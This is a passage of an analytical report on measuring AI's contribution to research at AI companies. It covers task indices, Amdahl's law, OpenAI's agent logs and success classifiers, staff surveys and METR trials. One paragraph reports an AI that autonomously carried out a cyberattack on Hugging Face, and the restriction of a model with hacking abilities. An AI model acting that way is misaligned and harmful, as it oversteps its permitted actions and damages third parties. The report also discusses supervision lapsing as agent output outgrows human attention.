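Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar difficulty, because people buy less of whatever becomes expensive. One solution is to price a fixed basket of goods. A company could likewise fix each task's weight at the hours the task took in, say, 2024. Monitoring would then keep its weight of 50% however fast it became. But the basket goes out of date. The team will use its 45 spare hours for something, perhaps for experiments that it had no time for in 2024 and that have no weight in the index.

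Another option is to estimate how long people would have needed to do everything the team did in the month, as Epoch AI did for code changes in OpenAI's Codex repository. This accounts for new tasks, but it gives a lot of weight to work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

None of these weights reflects how important a task is. If planning, which Owen's participants valued highly, takes 3% of the hours, handing all of it to AI would raise an hours-weighted index by at most three points. Automating log-checking could easily raise the index more.

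Anthropic has published only aggregate shares, so outsiders can't recalculate the 26% with different weights. If it released each task's level and the hours people and agents spent on it, readers could choose weights that suit their question.

### From a share to a speed

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, notes that some observers take AI's growing role in research at leading companies as evidence that full automation is coming. A high share of work done by AI does not necessarily mean a large gain in speed, though the two are easily confused. The earlier formula for the overall speedup when AI does a fraction *p* of a project's work *s* times as fast, 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*), is known as Amdahl's law. It is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who used the idea to show the limits of adding processors to a computer.

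If AI does 26% of the work ten times as fast, the whole project goes 1.3 times as fast. Even if AI does that 26% instantly, the project goes only 1.35 times as fast. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, the project goes about 5.3 times as fast.

The formula works only if *p* is a share of the time the work took before automation. For the team where AI leads four tasks out of ten, using 40% gives a speedup of 1.56, but those tasks took only 10% of the hours, so the correct figure is 1.10. The team with the monitoring agent now does in 55 hours what used to take 100, a speedup of 1.8, but using the current share of 9% gives only 1.09. A published share with unknown weights can therefore overstate or understate the speedup.

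The index can be compared with METR's assessment of Anthropic, which looked at results. Over 11 weeks, a small METR team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

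If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Amdahl's law allows no more than 1.35 for a 26% share. The two figures can be reconciled, because work at level 3 also goes faster. For several kinds of work, the formula becomes

1 / (*p*₁ / *s*₁ + *p*₂ / *s*₂ + *p*₃ / *s*₃).

Suppose the 26% of the work that Claude leads goes ten times as fast, the 64% where it collaborates goes twice as fast, and the remaining 10% doesn't change. The work as a whole then goes about 2.2 times as fast. Out of every 100 hours the work used to take, the team saves about 23 on the part Claude leads and 32 on the part where it collaborates. These speeds are invented, but a modest speedup on most of the work can save more time than a huge speedup on a quarter of it.

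But speeding up researchers doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, since they also need compute for their experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which discusses a claim about Anthropic's Mythos model, guesses that AI progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. Redwood Research understands a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to imply that they would have to work about eight times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. Redwood Research interprets this as about forty times the normal speed, which it finds very hard to believe.

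Redwood Research's conversion implies that researchers would have to work nearly five times as fast for AI to be the main cause of a doubling in progress, well above the invented figure of 2.2. So Claude may speed up work more than the levels suggest, or progress may respond more strongly to researchers' speed than Redwood Research guessed. The estimate of a doubling could also be too high. Lorica notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI may be improving fastest.

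The estimate still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### Compute or people as the limit

If AI takes over most research tasks, something else, possibly compute, will limit the pace of research. A company might have the equivalent of a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips for testing their ideas.

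How much this would slow things down depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. A common formula for progress, with compute *C* and research labour *L* given equal weight, is

progress = (½ *C*^ρ + ½ *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where the elasticity is 1 / (1 − ρ). If it is very high, clever researchers can get by with few experiments. If it is close to zero, extra researchers just wait for machines. The table holds compute fixed and shows how many times faster progress becomes as research labour grows.

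| Research labour | Perfect substitutes | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 times as much | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times as much | 500 | 32 | 2.0 |

The last column again follows from Amdahl's law. Labour is half of the work, and compute is the other half and never gets faster, so progress can't reach twice its original speed however many artificial researchers the company adds.

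Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that AI progress could keep accelerating without more hardware. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training, so the same chips can run more experiments, and more capable researchers can learn more from each one. The main objection is that some methods work only in very large models, and testing them takes more compute as the models grow.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to test how easily research labour and compute substitute for each other. They first compared spending on researchers with total research compute, and found that the two substitute easily. They then adjusted for the growing size of the leading models, counting compute for less when it allowed fewer experiments at that size. This time labour and compute came out as complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, which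 makes a bottleneck likely. Four companies over about a decade provide a few dozen data points at most, all from before agents did much research. The result therefore depends more on the choice between the two economic models than on the data, and the right choice depends on how often researchers need an experiment near full scale.

METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't examine the reasoning. The observed pace alone can't resolve the dispute, because with twice the labour the three columns in the table range only from 1.3 to 1.5, while METR's own range is 1.1 to 2.9. The columns differ clearly only once AI has multiplied research labour many times.

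The other candidate is people's attention. According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes one future in which people still set the direction, but companies of 100 do the work of 10,000 or more. Somebody in such a company would have to keep up with what the agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that human attention was already the bottleneck for the output of agents. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced.

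People can get around this limit by reading less or by having AI read for them. Either way the work speeds up, but the person who approves a result knows less about it. On the rating scale, a task moves from level 4 to level 5 when people stop supervising it, whether they stop because the agent no longer makes mistakes or because they ran out of time. A rise in level 5 work would therefore be hard to interpret without separate evidence on defects.

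### Tasks that appear and disappear

The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates Anthropic's index. He projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that research there could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

Projections of the share of work that Claude leads depend heavily on the assumed curve. If the share rises in a straight line from 1% in January 2026 through 26% in August, it passes 50% in about March 2027 and reaches 100% in the spring of 2028. On an S-shaped curve, the usual pattern when a new technology spreads, it passes 50% in October 2026 and 90% by March 2027. Neither curve gives a date for full automation (level 5), because the share of work at that level was zero in August and there is no trend to extend.

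Epoch AI raises a more basic objection to its own list, which is that the tasks themselves will change. A human researcher writes a memo to summarise the main findings, but AI systems might share what they learned in other ways. The memo would then stay on the list as a task that nobody had automated or needed to automate. AI might also make progress by routes that don't resemble human research, and a list of human tasks would then leave out the work that mattered. A reader of Redwood Research made a related complaint that the fraction of work done by AI is a relatively useless measure because it ignores how AI changes what work a company does.

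Automation is already creating new tasks. Wilmers and colleagues describe employees at Anthropic doing "meta-work", such as building tools that show what their agents are doing, which few researchers needed before they had agents to watch. If a company adds such tasks to the list, AI's share can fall as a result of automation, because people do most of them. If it leaves them out, the index covers a shrinking part of people's jobs.

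Epoch AI invites corrections and suggests redoing the ratings as AI improves. Revising the list of tasks makes it more accurate, but forecasters then can't follow a trend across versions unless somebody also keeps rating the old one.

Choosing what to try is among the tasks most likely to change in this way. In the sparse attention example, a researcher picked three variants to test because each one took effort to build. If agents can build and test 300 overnight and keep whichever scores best, nobody has to choose which three to test. "Decide which variants to test" could stay on the list at level 2 because a person would still be in charge of that decision, even though it would no longer affect the result. The choice would instead depend on how the variants are scored, which a person or an AI system would have decided.

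## Logs of agent use and experiments inside AI companies

AI companies keep logs of how long agents run, how many tokens they produce and how many experiments researchers start. These figures depend less on judgement than task ratings, which require someone to decide who led the work, but it still takes some care to work out what they measure. OpenAI published two sets of such figures, on 6 September and 18 November 2026, based largely on its researchers' use of coding agents such as its own Codex.

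### Running time

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation had 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. OpenAI calculates this ratio by adding up the agents' running time across the organisation and counting every eight hours as one workday. Before June 2026, the agents' total was lower than the humans' total.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio into 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. The hours add up quickly because one person can run several agents at once, and those agents can start subagents, whose time also counts. A single agent running day and night for each person at work would log almost as much.

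The figure has since grown to an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to the November report as cited in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The article describes this as an elevenfold increase, which implies a starting point of about 0.5, so the comparison probably begins before June.

The increase to 5.7 raises the agents' share of all workdays from 76% to 85%, but these percentages don't measure how much of the work agents do. For example, one researcher's agents might log 24.8 hours in a day. One agent watches a training run overnight, mostly waiting. Four others each spend two hours on the same bug, and the researcher keeps the best fix. The last one writes a plotting script in 48 minutes.

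| What the agents did | Running time | Time a person would need |
|---|---|---|
| Watched a training run | 16 hours | 1 hour |
| Fixed a bug, four times over | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| Wrote a plotting script | 0.8 hours | 3 hours |
| Total | 24.8 hours | 8 hours |

A person could have done all this in one eight-hour workday, checking the training run now and then. If the researcher also worked eight hours, the agents did half of that day's work.

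The 76% figure can also be too low. If the agents had spent all 24.8 hours writing code that would take a person three times as long, they would have done 74.4 hours' worth of work, or 90% of the total. The figure also depends on how fast the model runs. If OpenAI ran the same model twice as fast, the agents could finish the same tasks in half the time, and their share of workdays would fall from 76% to 61%.

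Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, argues against reading the ratio as a threefold speedup, because running time doesn't measure discoveries, successful experiments or improvements to models. OpenAI repeats the figure in *The work now within reach*, an essay about business customers, where it argues that more capable models make more work worth doing. If so, some of the agents' time goes to jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do, and that time replaces no human labour.

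The ratio is also an average over a varied group. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. If nine people ran one agent-workday each and a tenth person ran 22, the average would be 3.1, although none of them ran close to that number. Heavy use does seem common at OpenAI, however. According to The Rundown AI, over two thirds of the researchers had four or more agents working in parallel at the busiest point of an average day.

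### What the tokens cost and what they are for

OpenAI also measures agent use in dollars. It values the tokens each researcher's agents use at the list prices outside programmers pay, then reports the median and 90th percentile across researchers. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI's chart shows the median staying around $150 a day in June and July, then climbing steeply to about $600 in late August.

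The October figures come from the November report, as cited in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The September values can be calculated from the growth since September that EconoTimes also gives, 62% for the median and 105% for the 90th percentile.

| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
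| September | about $1,480 | about $11,200 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

The median roughly quadrupled in two months, but researchers didn't necessarily give agents four times as much to do. OpenAI lists several other possible causes, including a shift to more expensive models, changes in how the models behave, and changes to the agent harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work.

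In a hypothetical example, a researcher whose agents use 100 million tokens a day at $6 per million spends $600 a day. If a new model costs $15 per million and reasons at greater length, so that the same tasks take 160 million tokens, the daily bill rises to $2,400. A similar change may explain part of the real increase, since average running time less than doubled between the two reports while the median value quadrupled. This is only weak evidence, because an average and a median can move differently for other reasons.

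List prices also differ from OpenAI's costs, because the company runs its own models. If it halved the price it charges customers, the same usage would appear to be worth half as much.

Counting tokens avoids the price problem. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues), a study of Codex by OpenAI staff and outside academics, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The starting point was low, since a 50-fold rise to $150 a day would have begun at about $3 a day if prices per token had stayed the same. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens over the same months. Much of the growth among researchers may therefore reflect a change in how everyone at OpenAI worked, rather than AI becoming especially good at research.

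For the September report, OpenAI classified its research agents' tokens by the six phases in Epoch AI's task list. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August, the agents were producing more tokens in every category, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of runs. High-level planning still made up very little of their output.

That finding fits the idea that people do the planning, but it's weaker evidence than it looks. An agent might write 30,000 tokens of code to compare three kinds of sparse attention, then 300 tokens recommending one. The recommendation would be about 1% of the output, but it might decide what happens next. Shares can also hide growth. If agents produced ten times as many tokens in every category, they would write ten times as much about planning, but its share would stay the same.

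OpenAI separately measures where its people direct their effort, classifying their contributions by research area and tallying them in workweeks. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) rose by 77% from January to September, the largest absolute rise of any area. OpenAI calls the tally a proxy, not a full count of time worked. It links the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of a security incident in July. The percentage doesn't show whether safety's share of research grew, because that depends on how much other areas grew.

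### Experiments and requests for help

Experiments are closer to research results than tokens are. OpenAI has tracked the number of experiments per active experimenter since January 2025, and the number reached a new high in August 2026. It rose as use of Codex grew. But OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew a great deal over the period, so researchers could probably have run more experiments even without agents.

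The average per active experimenter can also rise because less active people stop running experiments and drop out of the denominator. Suppose ten people run 100 experiments a month, with two enthusiasts running 30 each and the other eight running five each. The average is ten. If the eight stop, the average for active experimenters rises to 30 while the total falls to 60. OpenAI's total may well have risen, but that can't be inferred from this ratio.

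Agents may also change what people count as an experiment. A researcher who has to set up each run by hand might test three variants of sparse attention once each. With an agent, the same researcher might try each variant with eight settings, which makes 24 experiments. The extra runs could show that one variant works only with particular settings, or they could just confirm what three runs had already shown.

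August's record coincided with restrictions on OpenAI's most advanced work. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had paused some training of its latest models after its AI autonomously carried out a cyberattack on another company, Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model to more secure environments because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI then examined its allocation of chips for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. In the week after the restriction, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

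Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of these chips before the new restrictions, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI interprets this as researchers moving some of their training and experiments to other models, which is also consistent with what staff told it. So a company can run a record number of experiments while it holds back work on its strongest model, and the count alone would not show the slowdown.

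Another measure is how often researchers ask each other for help. OpenAI counted new posts per day, excluding replies, in one of the main internal channels where researchers seek technical support. The number fell during 2026, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. Attendance also fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. Employees said that agents are very good at solving problems with OpenAI's internal infrastructure.

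I find the number of requests for help more persuasive than the token counts, because nobody has much reason to inflate or suppress it, and a stuck researcher will presumably still ask. But it covers only one kind of work, and better documentation or more reliable systems would also reduce it. It also doesn't show how much time anyone saved. If requests fell from 40 to 20 a day and each took a colleague 15 minutes to answer, support teams would save five hours a day. The researchers might save much more if they no longer had to wait for a reply, or less if the agent's first answer was often wrong.

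### How OpenAI counts a success

None of these measures shows whether the agents did their tasks well. To assess this, OpenAI uses an agentic classifier, an AI agent that examines and sorts records of other agents' work. The analysis groups tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them, looks for evidence of how each one turned out, and identifies interventions, where a person corrected or redirected the agent partway through.

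The November report gives the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human intervention. According to EconoTimes, that share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

The success rates for 1 August to 18 October, 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, also count only tasks the agent completed unaided. The other 75% of the coding tasks therefore include any that an agent finished after one correction from a person, although some coverage implied that all of them were failures.

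According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If agents had succeeded on 60% of all tasks of this length, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help.

Success with help is closer to what a researcher gets from an agent in practice, while unaided success is a better guide to how long the researcher can leave it alone. Neither figure distinguishes small interventions, such as telling an agent which folder to use, from large ones, such as explaining why its whole approach is wrong.

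A task could count as unaided even if a person had to approve the result. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Nobody corrected Claude along the way, but a person made the final decision.

A fall in interventions could also mean people are paying less attention. At 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, a researcher who did nothing but supervise would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent time, and at 5.7, less than 11 minutes. If researchers miss mistakes they would once have corrected, and the classifier misses them too, the unaided success rate goes up.

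The September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and OpenAI's chart of success rates also omitted points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Dropping small samples is sensible. Dropping uncertain outcomes can matter more, because the missing tasks could all have succeeded or all have failed. If the classifier leaves out a fraction *u* of tasks and finds a success rate *r* among the rest, the true rate for all of them lies between

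*r*(1 − *u*) and *r*(1 − *u*) + *u*.

If the November figures leave out a fifth of the tasks in this way, the rate for two-to-four-hour tasks was between 18% and 38% in March and between 37% and 57% in October. These ranges barely overlap, so only an extreme pattern of missing outcomes could account for the whole increase. A milder bias is quite likely, because the missing tasks are probably the more open-ended ones, where agents tend to be weaker. For example, an analysis of why a model got worse often has no clear outcome, unlike a bug fix that passes its tests.

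OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison. The March and October figures should therefore be comparable with each other, but joining them to the January-to-July trend in the September report would be risky. Even a small change in how the classifier estimates human working time could raise success rates for both short and long tasks without any change in the agents' performance. For example, agents might succeed on 60 of 100 tasks in the one-to-two-hour group and 40 of 100 in the two-to-four-hour group. If a new classifier moved 20 tasks from the shorter group to the longer one, and agents had completed 10 of those, the success rates would rise to 62.5% (50 of 80) and 42% (50 of 120).

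### Better agents or easier tasks

The more serious difficulty is that researchers choose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents between March and October, so its figures could reflect that change as well as any change in the agents' ability. Grouping tasks by length helps only partly, because two tasks that each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

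Changes in which tasks people delegate could in principle produce the entire rise. In this invented example, all the tasks take a person two to four hours, and agents succeed on 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones in both months.

| | Easy tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | All tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 12 of 15 | 57 of 285 | 69 of 300 (23%) |
| October | 104 of 130 | 34 of 170 | 138 of 300 (46%) |

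The overall rate doubles only because researchers hand over many more of the easy tasks. This is still some progress, since knowing what to delegate makes agents more useful, but the rate stops rising once researchers have handed over all the easy tasks.

Changes in what researchers delegate can also hide improvement. Suppose agents' success rate rises from 80% to 90% on easy tasks and from 20% to 30% on hard ones. If researchers respond by delegating more hard work, so that easy tasks fall from half of the total to a quarter, the overall success rate drops from 50% to 45%. This may be the more realistic case for OpenAI, which reported in September that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. If tasks of a given length were also getting harder, the doubling understates how much the agents improved.

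A company could largely settle the matter with data it already has. It could sort the tasks by type and difficulty and report what the success rate would have been if the mix had stayed as it was in March. Giving a sample of the March tasks to the October agents would be a cleaner test, but the code and data those tasks depend on have since changed, and the company would have to recreate them.

Even a perfectly measured success rate wouldn't give AI's share of research, because it excludes the tasks that people keep for themselves. The share can rise while the success rate falls, or the reverse. If researchers delegate 30% of their two-to-four-hour tasks and agents complete 46% of those alone, agents do about 14% of all such tasks unaided. If researchers later delegate 80% and the success rate falls to 40%, the agents' share rises to 32%.

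Anthropic's index is an attempt to measure the share directly, and it put the work that Claude leads at 26%. The Rundown AI reports that the index weights tasks by human working time. Claude can lead a task even if a person has to correct it several times, so the 26% may include tasks that OpenAI wouldn't count as unaided successes.

### Logs from other developers and users

Anthropic has let outsiders see more of its internal data than it has published. METR, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, says its assessors saw the training compute used in each domain, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. These would help with the problems in OpenAI's figures, because an assessor who sees both compute and results can check whether more experiments result only from having more chips.

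In its assessment, METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was still able to publish its broad conclusions and a table of the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. OpenAI gives the public more numbers, but its reports present totals and trends without the task records behind them.

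The Codex study by Johnston and colleagues used an automated system designed to protect privacy to analyse use by three groups: people with personal accounts, people with accounts provided by their organisations, and OpenAI's own staff. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. Slightly more than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point in a week. By the autumn, most OpenAI researchers were running four or more at once on a typical day. The dates and thresholds differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that data on outside users would be a poor guide to agent use inside an AI company.

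The study also found a nearly tenfold rise in the share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. People may be asking for longer tasks, but this share also rises when they make more requests of any kind. If 1% of all requests are that long, someone who makes 10 requests has about a 10% chance of including one, while someone who makes 100 has a 63% chance. The share of requests that are long would be a better measure of how ambitious users have become.

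Comparisons with Google DeepMind or Chinese laboratories have the same problems of definition. Google's percentages of AI-generated code can't be converted into agent-workdays or success rates. If a Chinese laboratory reported three agent-workdays per researcher, it might be using agents either more or less heavily than OpenAI did in August, depending on whether it counted subagents, time spent waiting for experiments, and staff who manage research but don't do any.

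## Researchers' own estimates and the trials that test them

Agent logs record what the agents did, but not how long people would have taken to do the same research without them. There are two main ways to estimate the uplift that researchers get from AI. A company can ask its staff, which is easy, but they have to guess how the work would have gone without AI. Experimenters can also allow AI on some tasks, forbid it on others, and compare the times. These trials give better evidence, but they have become hard to run because many people no longer want to work without AI.

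### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that the figures a year earlier were 28% and 20%. But more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked people how much more they got done in the same time and offered bands such as 20–40%. The top band covered everything above 100%, and 14% of respondents chose it. Calculating an average requires assigning a number to that band, and using 300% instead of 110% would raise the average by about 27 percentage points, so an average taken from these bands can't be very precise.

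The questionnaire asked for respondents' names, and Anthropic acknowledges that staff who can't answer anonymously may exaggerate how much Claude helps them. Enthusiasts may also have been more likely to take part. About half of the respondents answered posts on Slack, the messaging service the company uses. The rest were among 207 people the survey team contacted directly, 31% of whom replied.

Respondents also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have been done otherwise, such as documentation, small tools and exploratory experiments. Suppose someone's monthly output rose from 100 units of work to 150. If Claude is involved in 59% of the 150, and 27% of that wouldn't otherwise have been done, such work makes up about 24 of the 50 extra units. So roughly half of the reported gain may be work that people hadn't thought worth doing when it took longer. Some of it could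 still be valuable, since quick experiments occasionally lead to important findings.

By April 2026, staff gave much higher estimates. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic put the uplift at around fourfold compared with no AI, based on a staff survey that METR (2026) describes as a Slack poll of 130 people.

The fourfold figure is a geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* answers. This limits the effect of a few very high answers. If four people answer 1.5, 2, 4 and 20, the ordinary mean is 6.9 and the geometric mean is 3.9, but half of them answered 2 or less. Anthropic says the real answers also varied widely, so "about four times" may not describe a typical researcher.

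Anthropic asked a separate group of 18 staff whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it already could. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its agent harness. METR later summarised these four as thinking it could do the job after three months, which is a stronger opinion. Even if the 18 had been a random sample, the share of all research staff who would give it a 50% chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 45%. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the answers with respondents, as had happened with the previous model.

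Safety assessments can depend heavily on small surveys like this one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that in February 2026 Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests couldn't settle the question because the model had done too well on them. The staff's estimates of their productivity gain from using the model ranged from 30% to 700%. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave more weight to its everyday experience of using the model, which is harder for outsiders to check than a survey.

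Anthropic also followed up early reports from staff that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than people first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. A productivity survey can't detect this difference, because a researcher saves the same amount of time whether the idea came from a colleague or the model.

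### What a fourfold gain could mean

Redwood Research objected that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey behind the fourfold figure, not even the question. An employee who answers "four times" might mean that, without AI, everyone at the company would have to work four times as fast to do equally well. The answer could also mean that the company would need four times as many staff, which is a much smaller gain because many tasks have to happen in order and more people can't speed them up. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI, even if employees would have skipped half of it in that case.

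Redwood Research's own guess was that AI helped Anthropic about as much as having everyone work 1.55 times as fast. It thought that well-informed employees would also choose a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. Its rough model of how this affects the pace of AI progress is

pace = ⅔ × *s*^0.55 + ⅓,

where *s* is how many times as fast people work and the compute for experiments stays the same. The two thirds is a guess at how much progress comes from better methods, with the rest coming from larger training runs. If people work four times as fast, AI progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.75. At 1.55 times as fast, the factor is only about 1.2. Anthropic's own estimate for a fourfold uplift was also below 2.

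METR tried to avoid this ambiguity in its own survey of 349 technical workers, run between February and April 2026. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer tasks would have taken without AI, and about the value of the work. It asked three questions about value, including how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, all working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answer was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the question.

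AI can increase the speed of someone's work by more than it increases the work's value. METR gives the example of a person who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would take 30 times as long without AI, and whose other work AI doesn't speed up. In a 40-hour week, that is 4 hours on the website and 36 on everything else. Without AI, the same output would have taken 120 + 36 = 156 hours, so the person could truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is worth no more than 4 hours of ordinary work, the value of the week's work hasn't risen.

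Respondents to METR's survey also thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, and they expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. METR plans to survey the same people again and could then compare their forecasts with what they report at the time.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and over a third of the sample were academics and PhD students, who may use AI differently from researchers at AI companies. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may be better at judging uplift because they know about METR's earlier research on how people overestimate it, or that research may have made them too sceptical. Seven respondents gave answers of 10 or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

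For its November report, OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep AI, rather than how much time it saved them. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to keep the most advanced coding agents. If that is the most they would give up, a team of six with agents does about as much as a team of ten without them, so the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is close to METR's estimates and well below Anthropic's fourfold figure.

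The conversion assumes that a team's output is proportional to its size. If the last four people each add less than each of the first six, losing them cuts output by less than 40%, and agents multiply output by less than 1.7. But researchers may undervalue agents because they are reluctant to give up colleagues, even in a hypothetical question. Their answers also depend on whether they imagined working with no agents or with last year's.

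METR asked a similar question about pay. The median respondent would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the employer gets most of the benefit when someone does more valuable work.

Recommendations differ somewhat on who should answer such surveys. METR recommends asking managers or staff who study productivity, because they may judge the value of someone's work more accurately than that person does. Redwood Research prefers the views of employees who have thought carefully about what uplift means to an unbiased sample of all employees, and would like a third party to ask the questions. Chan and colleagues suggest regularly surveying researchers about each type of task separately. A company could then see whether AI helps its safety researchers as much as it helps the people who train its models.

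Surveys that ask about each task separately can still understate the gains from AI, however. Once AI does a task completely, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave the gain out of their answers. People also get used to tools and expect more of them, so researchers may rate the same help lower a year later.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

A survey can't show whether its respondents are right. METR tested this directly in a randomised trial between February and June 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 participants were experienced developers of open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

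Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and broke up anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. All the developers recorded their screens and reported their working time after each task.

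The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR calculated the effect of AI as

(average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

By this measure, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the analysis corrected for this.

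Developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. But measured times showed that a task that took an hour without AI took 71 minutes with it. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting that AI would shorten the tasks by 39% and machine learning researchers predicting 38%.

The developers forecast fairly accurately which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is what respondents to a productivity survey have to estimate.

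Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and AI performed worse in large, complex codebases. It also lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. Its output was unreliable enough that the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Finally, the developers used AI partly because they were too optimistic about how much it would help.

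Anthropic argued that its staff's estimates might be more accurate because the staff had learned not to give Claude the kinds of work that went badly in METR's trial. This is plausible, but METR's developers could also choose to work without AI on any task, and they still took longer when AI was allowed. However, they had less practice, as only 44% had used Cursor before.

The slowdown measured in the trial is out of date, because the tools were much weaker than current agents. The participants were also maintaining familiar software, not doing AI research. The trial is still good evidence that people can use AI for months and be wrong about whether it makes them faster.

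### Why the trial became harder to run

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on a wider range of projects. In February 2026, it published the results and explained why it no longer trusted the design (METR, 2026). A negative number in the table means that AI shortened the tasks.

| Developers | Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
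|---|---|---|---|
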